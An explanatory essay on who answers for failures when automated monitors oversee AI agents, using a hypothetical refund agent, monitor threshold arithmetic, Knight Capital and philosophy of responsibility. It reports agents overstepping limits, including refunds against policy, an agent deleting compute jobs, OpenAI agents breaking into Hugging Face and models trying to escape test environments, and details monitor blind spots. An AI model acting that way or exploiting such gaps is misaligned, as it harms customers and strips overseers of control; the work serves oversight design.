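# Who is responsible when automated systems monitor AI agents

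## AI agents, automated monitors and the meanings of responsibility

Organisations use AI agents to answer customers, move money and change records, and they use other automated systems to watch those agents. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking several actions, such as calling software tools, with limited human direction. A monitor is an automated system that examines an agent's actions or records and flags, blocks or reports some of them. When an agent causes harm and its monitor fails to prevent it, somebody has to explain the failure, repair it and perhaps pay for it. Who that is depends on contracts, job descriptions, law and what people mean by "responsible".

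A hypothetical retailer uses AI agents to handle refunds, and they take 100,000 actions a day. A customer sends back a coat that cost $180. The agent matches her parcel to the wrong order, pays $180 to a stranger and closes the case. The retailer has bought a monitor, a second AI model that checks the record of every refund against the returns policy. The record contains an order for $180, a return within the permitted period and a payment of $180, so the monitor raises no alert. Three weeks later the customer asks where her money is. The product team, which built the agent, replies that the agent passed its tests and that catching wrong payments is the risk team's job. The risk team runs the monitor, but only to enforce the returns policy, and it thinks customer operations is responsible for matching parcels to orders. Customer operations handles the cases that are sent to it, and it never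 received an alert about this one.

Real agents have failed in similar ways. In Digital Today, Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, described a customer-service agent that ignored its company's refund policy and approved refunds on its own. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic repeated the trial with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. A supervising agent may therefore help in one setting but fail to prevent losses in another.

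Quarrels like the one between the teams also happen in real companies. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) summarises a survey of business decision-makers at large companies, in which 37% reported that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

### What agents and monitors do

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that experts have not settled on one definition of an agent. The agents it covers are built around a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that can produce plans and instructions as well as prose. The model has written instructions, a memory, and tools for acting on other systems, and a log records what the agent does.

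IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on which systems it can reach and whether it may only read them or also change them. Autonomy is how freely it can choose its own steps. An agent could have wide autonomy but do little damage because it runs in a sealed test environment. The refund agent has a fairly narrow task, but it can write to the payment system, and money sent to a stranger is hard to recover.

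Human involvement also varies. IMDA's scale runs from a person approving every action the agent proposes to a person observing what the agent does, perhaps by auditing the log later. The retailer chose to put its refund agents at the observing end, which is why the monitor matters so much.

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as holding every refund above $500 or raising an alert when an agent repeatedly fails to open a database. Rules are predictable and easy to inspect, and IMDA prefers such fixed safeguards for higher-risk actions. A rule that compared the parcel's tracking number with the order number would have stopped the payment for the coat, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

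Other monitors use statistics. A trained classifier is a program that has learned from past examples, usually labelled by people, to sort new cases into categories such as "fraud" and "normal". Related methods look for sequences of actions that differ from an agent's usual pattern. Neither approach would be likely to flag the coat refund, since a $180 refund to an existing customer looks like thousands of others.

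In a third approach, another language model checks the agent's record for problems. IMDA regards model-based safeguards as most useful when a risk is hard to describe in fixed rules. Such a monitor might notice that the customer wrote about a coat while the order listed boots, even if no rule covered that mismatch. But its judgement depends on what the record includes. If the record contains only the wrong order, with no tracking number and no message from the customer, it will be consistent with a correct refund.

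Some monitors check an action before it takes effect and can block it, while others review the log afterwards and can only report. A blocking monitor can prevent the loss from a mistaken refund, but it can also block a refund that the retailer owes, and the organisation must then answer for that second kind of error.

### Why automated systems have taken over the watching

If a person needed one minute to check each of the 100,000 actions the retailer's agents take in a day, the checking would take about 1,667 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of about 208 people working without breaks. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, it would cost about $33,000 a day, or 33 cents an action, and much of that would be spent on confirming trivial steps such as looking up an address. Human checking would also be too slow, because the agents take more than one action a second around the clock, and a customer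 in a chat window will not wait for a queue of human checkers to clear.

IMDA concludes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". It still wants human approval at significant checkpoints, including irreversible actions such as payments, along with automated monitoring. Instead of checking every action, people choose which actions need a check and deal with what the monitor flags. In this role they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports, or to miss problems it does not report, despite contrary evidence.

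It is harder to say how many organisations are in the retailer's position, because surveys differ in their respondents and questions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

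The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked British financial firms a looser question and got a much higher figure. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, and most of the agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. In Hong Kong, the securities regulator found that 30% of the institutions it surveyed used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*. These percentages are not directly comparable, but they suggest that large organisations now commonly have agents and much less often let them act alone on important matters.

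Most organisations that use AI agents still do not let them pay out money. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that already use agents. Of these organisations, 60% used agents for customer-facing tasks, while 21% let them initiate financial transactions. British financial firms were more cautious. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even including planned deployments.

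EY also found that 52% of leaders said their organisations applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents, and 99% reported at least one issue or near miss in the past year that needed intervention. The 99% figure includes wrong actions that a control blocked before they had any effect, and EY did not measure severity, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The monitoring figure deserves more attention because it means that nearly half of these organisations do not monitor most of their agents live.

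The number of agents inside a single organisation can also grow quickly. The Bank of England, which has 5,800 employees, has 2,000 agents and expects to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*.

### What can happen when a monitor watches an agent

An oversight outcome is the result of what the agent did, what the monitor did and what people did next. Four outcomes raise questions of responsibility.

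| Outcome | The agent's action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | It started a payment to the wrong customer | The monitor flagged the payment and a person stopped it |
| Miss | It paid the wrong customer | The monitor flagged nothing |
| False alarm | It prepared a refund that the retailer owed | The monitor flagged or blocked the refund |
| Alert without action | It paid the wrong customer | The monitor flagged the payment and nobody acted in time |

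Most of the 100,000 daily actions are harmless and trigger no alert. On the day itself, the retailer cannot tell them apart from misses, because a miss triggers no alert either. It learned about the coat only because the customer complained.

Engineers usually describe a monitor by its miss rate, the share of harmful actions that it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags. Neither rate measures whether anyone acts on the alerts, so a retailer whose monitor has low rates of both could still keep paying strangers.

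### The parties

The refund involves several parties. The model developer trained the language model inside the agent. The monitor supplier built and sold the monitor. The deploying organisation is the retailer, which put both systems into use. The retailer may have an accountable owner, the named person who must answer for a system's results and has the authority to change or stop it. It may also have reviewers, who examine individual alerts or approval requests and often have no authority over the system. The affected person is the customer who is missing her $180, though the stranger who received the money and may have to return it is arguably affected too.

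One organisation can fill several of these positions. A retailer that built its own monitor would be both supplier and deployer. Other accounts divide the roles differently. Gardhouse and colleagues follow the European Union's AI Act in distinguishing the model provider, the system provider and the deployer, while IMDA adds platform providers, tooling providers and end users. Neither scheme has a separate category for the supplier of a monitor, although in the refund case the supplier may have known most about what the monitor could not detect. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between the parties. The retailer knows its returns policy and the model developer knows the model's weaknesses, but neither necessarily knows what the other needs to be told.

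Organisations also divide duties internally. IMDA describes how the professional services firm PwC Singapore did this for a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A risk team advises on controls. The team that built the application also maintains its guardrails and monitors for changes in the underlying model. Specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it, and a use case owner remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight. The retailer's three teams had no such owner. But PwC's arrangement also relies on specialists reading every output, which the retailer cannot afford, so appointing an owner might not give the retailer the same protection.

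### Four senses of "responsible"

In the dispute over the coat, "responsible" can mean doing a task, answering for the result, being to blame or being legally liable. These distinctions come from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his scheme by analysing the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". It lists causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility.

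Checking the refund was the monitor's task. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can have tasks, but they hold that it cannot have legal or moral duties. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and in the researchers' view such systems are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Responsibility in the other three senses must therefore fall to a person or an institution.

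Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what happened, whether or not one was at fault. If the retailer had named its head of refunds as accountable owner, she would owe the customer and the board an explanation of a payment she never saw. Porter and colleagues do not list answerability separately, but it fits best among the duties that come with a role.

Blame requires more. If the supplier's engineers had found in testing that the monitor passes refunds matched to the wrong order, but left this out of the manual, they would deserve blame, even though they work for another company and no customer has heard of them. *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on the same taxonomy, separates two questions that people tend to merge when they assign blame: whether an actor contributed voluntarily, and whether others hold the actor to account for the outcome.

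Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, would most plausibly fall on the retailer. For businesses selling in Britain, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), states that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent.

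So the monitor had the task, the head of refunds owed the explanation, the supplier's engineers were to blame and the retailer was liable. With different facts, two or three of these responsibilities would fall on the same party. For example, if the founder of a small firm built the monitor, ignored its known defect and traded in her own name, she might bear all of them except the task.

Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. By that test, the agent's wrong match, the monitor's failure to flag it, and the decision to leave tracking numbers out of the record, whoever made it, were all causes. An investigator needs to know all three to prevent a repeat, but they do not establish who owes what to whom. Porter and colleagues call causal responsibility a necessary condition of liability, but *What's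 my role?* notes that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. Employers, for example, can be liable for what their employees do, and the CMA's comparison suggests that the same reasoning could apply to agents.

The three teams were arguing about tasks. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and compatible with the holder's other duties. "Monitor the refunds" is not clearly stated, because the risk team could read it as enforcing the returns policy while the product team read it as catching every wrong payment. The retailer should settle which meaning applies before the next parcel arrives. The customer doesn't need to wait for that, because her claim to the $180 is against the retailer, whichever team had the job.

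## How an alert gets from a monitor to a person

The $180 for the coat went to a stranger before anyone at the retailer had looked at the case. A person can stop a wrong refund only if the agent's action leaves a record, the monitor flags that record, and the alert reaches someone who can act on it in time. People at the retailer or its suppliers set up each of these steps, often months before the refund.

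| Step | What goes in | What comes out | The human choice behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A customer's request | A payment or a changed record | What the agent may do without approval |
| Log entry | The action | A record of the action | What to log, and for which agents |
| Detection | The record | A score, and an alert if the score is high enough | Which records the monitor reads, and where the threshold lies |
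| Ranking | The day's alerts | A queue in order of urgency | What counts as urgent |
| Escalation | An alert from the queue | A message to a particular person | Whom to call, and how quickly |
| Human decision | The alert and the evidence | A confirmed problem or a dismissal | How much time and information the reviewer gets |
| Stop or repair | A confirmed problem | A recovered payment, a paused agent or a corrected fault | Who may stop the agent |

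The later steps matter even when the monitor blocks a payment, because someone has to decide whether to release it.

### From the action to the alert

When the retailer let the refund agent pay refunds without approval, it decided how much harm a wrongly matched parcel could do. If it had required approval for refunds above $100, a person would have seen the coat refund before the agent paid it.

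Software then writes the action to a log. In the coat case, the log lacked only the tracking numbers, but sometimes a log leaves out a whole agent. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a report by Anthropic, describes an employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

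Next, the monitor reads the record, scores how suspicious it looks and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. This step can fail for a long time without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but the classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the recording of their flags, as ai.rud.is explains. For eleven months, the lack of flags looked the same as if every exchange had been harmless. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

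### One day of alerts

Suppose that 100 of the retailer's 100,000 daily actions are harmful, and that its monitor has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The monitor flags 95 of the harmful actions and misses the other five. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless actions, producing 999 false alarms. The reviewers therefore receive 1,094 alerts, of which 95, or about 8.7%, are real. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each takes about 91 hours, so the retailer needs 12 people working eight-hour shifts. At $20 an hour, this costs about $1,800 a day, compared with about $33,000 for checking every action.

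If the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is one in a thousand, a monitor that flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones will be wrong in more than nine in ten of its alerts. Harmless actions are so much more common that even 1% of them far outnumber the harmful ones. For the same reason, halving the false alarm rate would raise the share of real alerts from 8.7% to 16%, while halving the miss rate would raise it only to 8.9%.

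Serious failures can be much rarer than this. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems without authorisation. A monitor with the retailer's error rates would have raised about 1,410 false alarms on those runs and five or six true ones, so about one alert in 250 would have been real.

### What the threshold decides

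The miss rate and the false alarm rate both depend on where the retailer sets the threshold. Suppose the monitor scores each action from 0 to 100 and the figures above come from a threshold of 70. The rates for the other two thresholds below are also invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which a lower threshold catches more harmful actions and raises more false alarms.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of review | Harmful actions missed |
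|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 5% | 5,094 | 1.9% | 425 | 1 |
| 70 | 5% | 1% | 1,094 | 8.7% | 91 | 5 |
| 90 | 20% | 0.1% | 180 | 44% | 15 | 20 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 catches 15 more harmful actions a day and adds about $1,520 in wages, or roughly $100 for each one caught. That is worth paying if each harmful action costs $180. Lowering it further to 50 catches four more and adds about $6,670, or nearly $1,700 each. A retailer would probably refuse to pay that to save $180, but a hospital whose agents changed prescriptions might consider it well worth paying.

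These sums leave out the harm to other people. The customer with the missing refund waited three weeks for an answer, and the retailer's wage bill doesn't include her time. If the monitor blocks whatever it flags, a threshold of 50 also holds up nearly 5,000 harmless actions a day, including some refunds owed to customers.

Whoever sets the threshold at 70 therefore accepts that about five harmful actions a day will go unseen. Any imperfect monitor will miss some actions, but a person chose the setting that led to five, and the same monitor could have missed one or twenty at other settings. She may not have thought of it as a choice, particularly if she kept the supplier's default. In that case the retailer accepted a number of failures that it had never worked out, which will be hard to justify when a customer asks why nobody caught the error.

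The retailer can set different thresholds for different actions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. It recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, the action is hard to reverse or the agent has more freedom, and it classes financial transactions as irreversible. On this reasoning, the retailer should set a low threshold for payments and a high one for looking up an address. Its reviewers would then spend more of their 91 hours on actions that can lose someone money.

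### From the alert to a decision

Ranking matters when there are more alerts than reviewers have time to read. If the retailer employed eight reviewers instead of twelve, they could read 768 alerts in their combined 64 hours a day, leaving 326 unread. With the queue in no useful order, about 28 of the unread alerts would be real. Together with the five misses, 33 harmful actions would go unreviewed, most of them because of the staffing budget a manager set rather than the monitor's miss rate. A good ranking would put most of the 95 real alerts near the top. But if the retailer ranked alerts by the amount of money involved, a $180 refund might stay near the bottom every day.

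Some systems use a second automated check to shorten the queue. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sells a tool called Watcher that checks the actions of coding agents before they take effect. According to Inc. Russia, a fast general filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialised check, which can block them or ask a person to confirm them. Suppose the retailer added a second check that removed 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. Its reviewers would receive about 190 alerts a day, nearly half of them real, and would need about 16 hours to review them. About ten harmful actions would get through, half as many as with a threshold of 90, for almost the same amount of work. However, the retailer's own monitor would have flagged about five of those ten before the second check discarded them.

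Escalation means sending a person a message about an entry in the queue. It fails if the message goes to someone who is off duty, or to a shared mailbox where each reader assumes a colleague will deal with it. The retailer therefore has to choose who receives an urgent alert and who takes over if that person does not answer.

The reviewer then looks at the alert and the evidence and decides whether the problem is real. With the retailer's figures, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 91% of the time, and a long run of false alarms makes that tempting. Reviewers can also dismiss real problems, as happened at Anthropic, which uses automated monitors to find faults in its training environments, the sets of tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some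 flagged environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was also producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag.

A reviewer who confirms the coat error can try to recover the $180. But if the agent is making the same mistake with every returned coat, someone has to pause it, which delays refunds that customers are owed. A reviewer earning $20 an hour is unlikely to risk that without explicit permission. Unless the retailer has already decided who may pause the agents and on what evidence, the wrong payments will continue while people look for someone to ask.

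### Knight Capital's 97 e-mails

In 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital received automated messages about a fault in its trading software more than an hour before the fault began to cost it money. Nobody acted on them, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software was not AI, but the chain from message to person was much like the retailer's. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to which Knight consented without admitting or denying the findings.

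In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, and missed the eighth. That server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had included a function that counted the shares traded and stopped it from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. Knight moved that function in 2005 without retesting the old code. The signal that started the new code on seven servers started Power Peg on the eighth, where it no longer stopped when a customer's order was complete.

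On 1 August, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails referred to the order router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". They had detected the problem more or less by accident, since Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. The SEC identified nobody whose job was to act on them, and it concluded that a procedure that made them part of Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. That might have required a knowledgeable reader, because "Power Peg disabled" could easily be taken to mean that code Knight had not used for nine years was safely turned off.

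After the market opened, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, and Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raise automated alerts or stop orders. Technology staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC found that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

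### How AI developers monitor their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have described how they monitor the agents their staff use and test. Coverage at Anthropic varies widely by type of traffic, according to ai.rud.is. One monitor checks all responses with extended reasoning from common agent tools. Another, which also receives the instructions given to the model, checks 25% of common coding agents' actions that have significant effects, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest.

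Sampling on this scale greatly reduces what a monitor can catch. If the retailer's monitor read 25% of the records, it would flag about 24 of the 100 harmful actions a day instead of 95. If it read 0.2%, it would flag about one harmful action every five days. A sample can reveal a frequent fault, but it will probably miss a single wrong payment.

At Anthropic, another automated stage filters out false positives and passes researchers about 50 trajectories a week, each a full record of an agent's steps on a task. The retailer's monitor raises nearly as many alerts in an hour, though a refund record is much quicker to read.

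These monitors examine records after an agent has acted. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It had also built a classifier that works in real time during tests. When the classifier detects that a model is trying to break out of its test environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before that, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

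OpenAI sends some alerts to the person who gave the agent its task. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work alone for very long periods. The monitor follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would never have approved. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm is false. Knowing the task helps users recognise a false alarm, but they also want their work finished, which gives them a reason to dismiss a real one.

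OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often. When the company replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the misses to be low severity. It didn't publish a miss rate or a false alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how many failures its threshold lets through.

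OpenAI set deadlines for its most serious alerts after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but that OpenAI let the run continue. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes monitors that examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also developing software to end a test if nobody answers the page.

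The rule about pausing is sensible because it requires a pause when there is doubt, without proof that the danger is real. But the deadlines are goals, and OpenAI has not reported how often its staff meet them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the alert on 27 June came even earlier and did not prevent the attack.

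Taking half an hour to notify someone and another half hour to decide would also be too slow for many businesses. The retailer's agents take about 4,200 actions in an hour, and Knight built up its losing positions in 45 minutes. If an agent can move money that quickly, the monitor needs to be able to pause it automatically. The person who receives the alert can then decide whether to restart it.

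## Why responsibility for a missed failure is hard to place

When the monitor misses a wrong refund, no one receives an alert, so no reviewer can be at fault for dismissing it. One of the retailer's five misses that day was the $180 refund for the coat. Suppose another was a $120 refund for a pair of boots, which the agent also paid to the wrong customer. The names on the return label and the order did not match, but people often return parcels for their partners, so the monitor scored the refund at 62, below its threshold of 70, and sent no alert. Suppose also that the retailer had named its head of refunds as the accountable owner of both systems. She heard about the boots refund when the customer complained, and it is not obvious that she did anything wrong.

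### Knowledge and control

People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that to be responsible for an action, a person must know the particular facts surrounding it and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. The head of refunds seems to meet neither condition. She did not know that the agent had confused two orders, and she could not stop a payment she did not know about.

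The monitor is a large part of the reason. Her team sees the 1,094 alerts it raises each day but almost none of the other 98,906 actions, about one in 20,000 of which is harmful. If someone on her team read 100 randomly chosen unflagged records a day, they would find a harmful one about once every 200 days. After several months without finding any, she could easily conclude that there were none.

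She may still know the monitor's miss rate, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to make her responsible for a miss. Matthias argues that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this does not guarantee that a given lift will work properly, so the figure does not help settle who is responsible when one fails. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson is stricter with executives. He argues that an oil executive need not have foreseen that a particular drilling team would skip a procedure to be responsible. It is enough that the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because the company rewarded speed.

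Thompson's view fits the retailer better. The head of refunds makes decisions about 100,000 actions at a time, and for those decisions she needs to know the miss rate. She could therefore deserve blame for accepting an unreasonable miss rate, even though she never made a decision about this one pair of boots and knew nothing about it.

### How responsibility gets lost

People have traditionally assigned responsibility for machines by a rule that Matthias illustrates with a candle. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The rule works because the user knows what a candle normally does and can act accordingly.

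Matthias argues that this rule does not hold for learning machines. Engineers train a neural network on examples but cannot read what it has learned, so they can only test it. Some machines also go on learning while in use, so their behaviour changes after testing. Neither the manufacturer nor the user can then predict what the machine will do, and Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of its actions to be fairly held responsible for them. He calls this the responsibility gap. He doubts that human supervision can close it, because people often use these machines where supervision is impossible or too expensive. The retailer has handed the supervision to another machine, and if that machine is also a neural network, the head of refunds can predict its mistakes no better than the agent's.

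Responsibility can also be hard to assign when everyone involved is human. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. At the retailer, the product team built the agent, the risk team ran the monitor and a manager set the budget for reviewers. Each can say that their own part was small and that anyone else in the job would have done the same. Thompson rejects the second excuse because if it cleared one person, it would clear them all. He also objects to blaming only the organisation, because that treats careless and careful employees alike. But he concedes that after a large disaster, the individual faults may seem too small for the harm, even when added together.

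One person can also take far more of the blame than their control over the system justifies. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Such people are sometimes called "liability sponges".

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts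 that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public story concentrated on them when designers had built the misleading control room and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The head of refunds depends on her monitor much as those operators depended on their instruments. But no reviewer ever sees a refund that the monitor misses, so nobody is in the operator's position. The human closest to the failure may be the customer-service employee who takes the complaint.

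That employee can see that the agent paid a refund and closed the case, but she cannot reopen it. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies calls this kind of arrangement an accountability sink. A rule book or a computer system becomes one when it breaks the link between the people who make decisions and the people who suffer from them. The customer cannot reach whoever set the threshold, and that person never learns about the boots. The retailer therefore loses both someone to blame and the information that might have led it to choose a different threshold.

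### Is there really a gap?

Someone who accepts Matthias's argument could say that nobody is to blame for the mistaken refund, because no engineer could have predicted that the agent would confuse these two orders or that the monitor would score the refund at 62. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often spreads the cost through taxes or insurance, and the retailer could insure itself against losing $120. He does not think this is enough, and calls for changes in moral practice and legislation. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

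Although nobody could predict this refund, someone could have prevented it by setting the threshold to 60. Matthias discusses a similar choice in a system that diagnoses lung cancer. Its makers accepted more false alarms so that it would rarely miss a cancer. He thinks the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for the false alarms, because this was the correct choice, a false alarm being less dangerous than a missed cancer.

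In that example, both kinds of error harm the patient. At the retailer, false alarms mostly cost the company wages, while misses cost customers money. A threshold of 70 may still have been a reasonable compromise, but an investigator can ask whoever chose it to explain the choice.

Critics of the responsibility gap point to the choices people make when they build and deploy an agent. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that the word "autonomous" hides these choices. Engineers use it for a system that runs without instructions at every step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral rules. If an "autonomous" agent deletes a company's live database, people may talk as if it were autonomous in the philosophers' sense, even though people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Braham and van Hees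 (2009) likewise argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers writing on the problem of many hands have been too quick to conclude that responsibility is lost when people act together.

Tracing the choices works well in the coat case. The record contained nothing suspicious, so even a threshold of 50 would probably have missed it. An investigator would instead ask who left the tracking numbers out of the log. If an employee had warned that the numbers were missing and a manager had ignored her, the manager would deserve blame.

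Responsibility is harder to place in the case of the boots. The investigator could find out who set the threshold, who let the agent pay without approval and who set the budget for reviewers. But suppose that all of them had considered the harm to customers, compared it with the cost of more checking and arranged for quick repayment after a complaint. Each of them would then have had a good reason for their choice. Tracing the choices identifies the people who made them, but it establishes blame only if at least one of those people chose badly.

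Medsker and Virmani describe an "accountability vacuum" in which no single person controls every step, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing legal and ethical rules do not fit the failure. They don't claim that tracing is enough in practice.

### Answering without being at fault

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer an answer for cases in which everyone chose well. In their example, the leader of a research group has an agent handle her correspondence. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, so approving each one would defeat its purpose. Instead, she writes a "normative agenda" in advance, which sets out what the agent should achieve, what it may not do, which considerations matter when the rules run out, and when it must ask her. Later she reads the agent's records and revises the agenda. Over a week, the agent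 declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, but most of them happen to be with students who need supervision.

Baum and colleagues argue that she must answer to the students, even if her agenda was reasonable. Her role gives her a duty to guard against certain harms to them, just as a driver has a duty to guard against collisions. When she hands work to an agent, she carries out that duty by setting the agenda, checking the results and making changes. If one of those harms happens anyway, the people affected may demand an explanation from her.

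The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for ignoring a reason if they had no opportunity to respond to it, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from Kiener's earlier work. Someone who could not have prevented a harm when it happened may still have had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type, and that chance is enough to make her answerable. They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict offences in law, which do not require intention or negligence.

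The research leader owes the students an answer, and she is open to blame only if that answer fails. She can justify what happened by showing that the refusals were right. She can admit that the agenda had a gap but explain why nobody could fairly have expected her to notice it. She can also show that the harm lay outside her role, or that the agent did not cause it.

On this view, the head of refunds owes the customer an answer about the boots. "The monitor did not flag it" would be true but beside the point, because the customer is entitled to ask about the precautions, including why the retailer set the threshold at 70 and what it had arranged for the five customers a day it expected to fail. Strict answerability works better for this refund than the alternatives because the customer gets an explanation whether or not anyone was at fault. It does not get her the $120, and Baum and colleagues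 treat compensation as a separate matter.

They also classify the ways this kind of oversight can fail, so that the right party has to explain a failure. The examples below apply their classes to the retailer.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example at the retailer | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The person in charge gives incomplete or unsuitable instructions | Nobody tells the agent to refer mismatched names to a person | The person in charge |
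| Translation | The system cannot turn the instructions into a form the agent can use | The head of refunds sets the rule, but the software fails to pass it on | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent does not follow the instructions, and the safeguards fail to make it do so | The agent ignores the rule, and the monitor lets the payment through | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly checks the records against the instructions | Complaints about wrong refunds go unread | The person in charge, or the provider if the system makes the records unusable |

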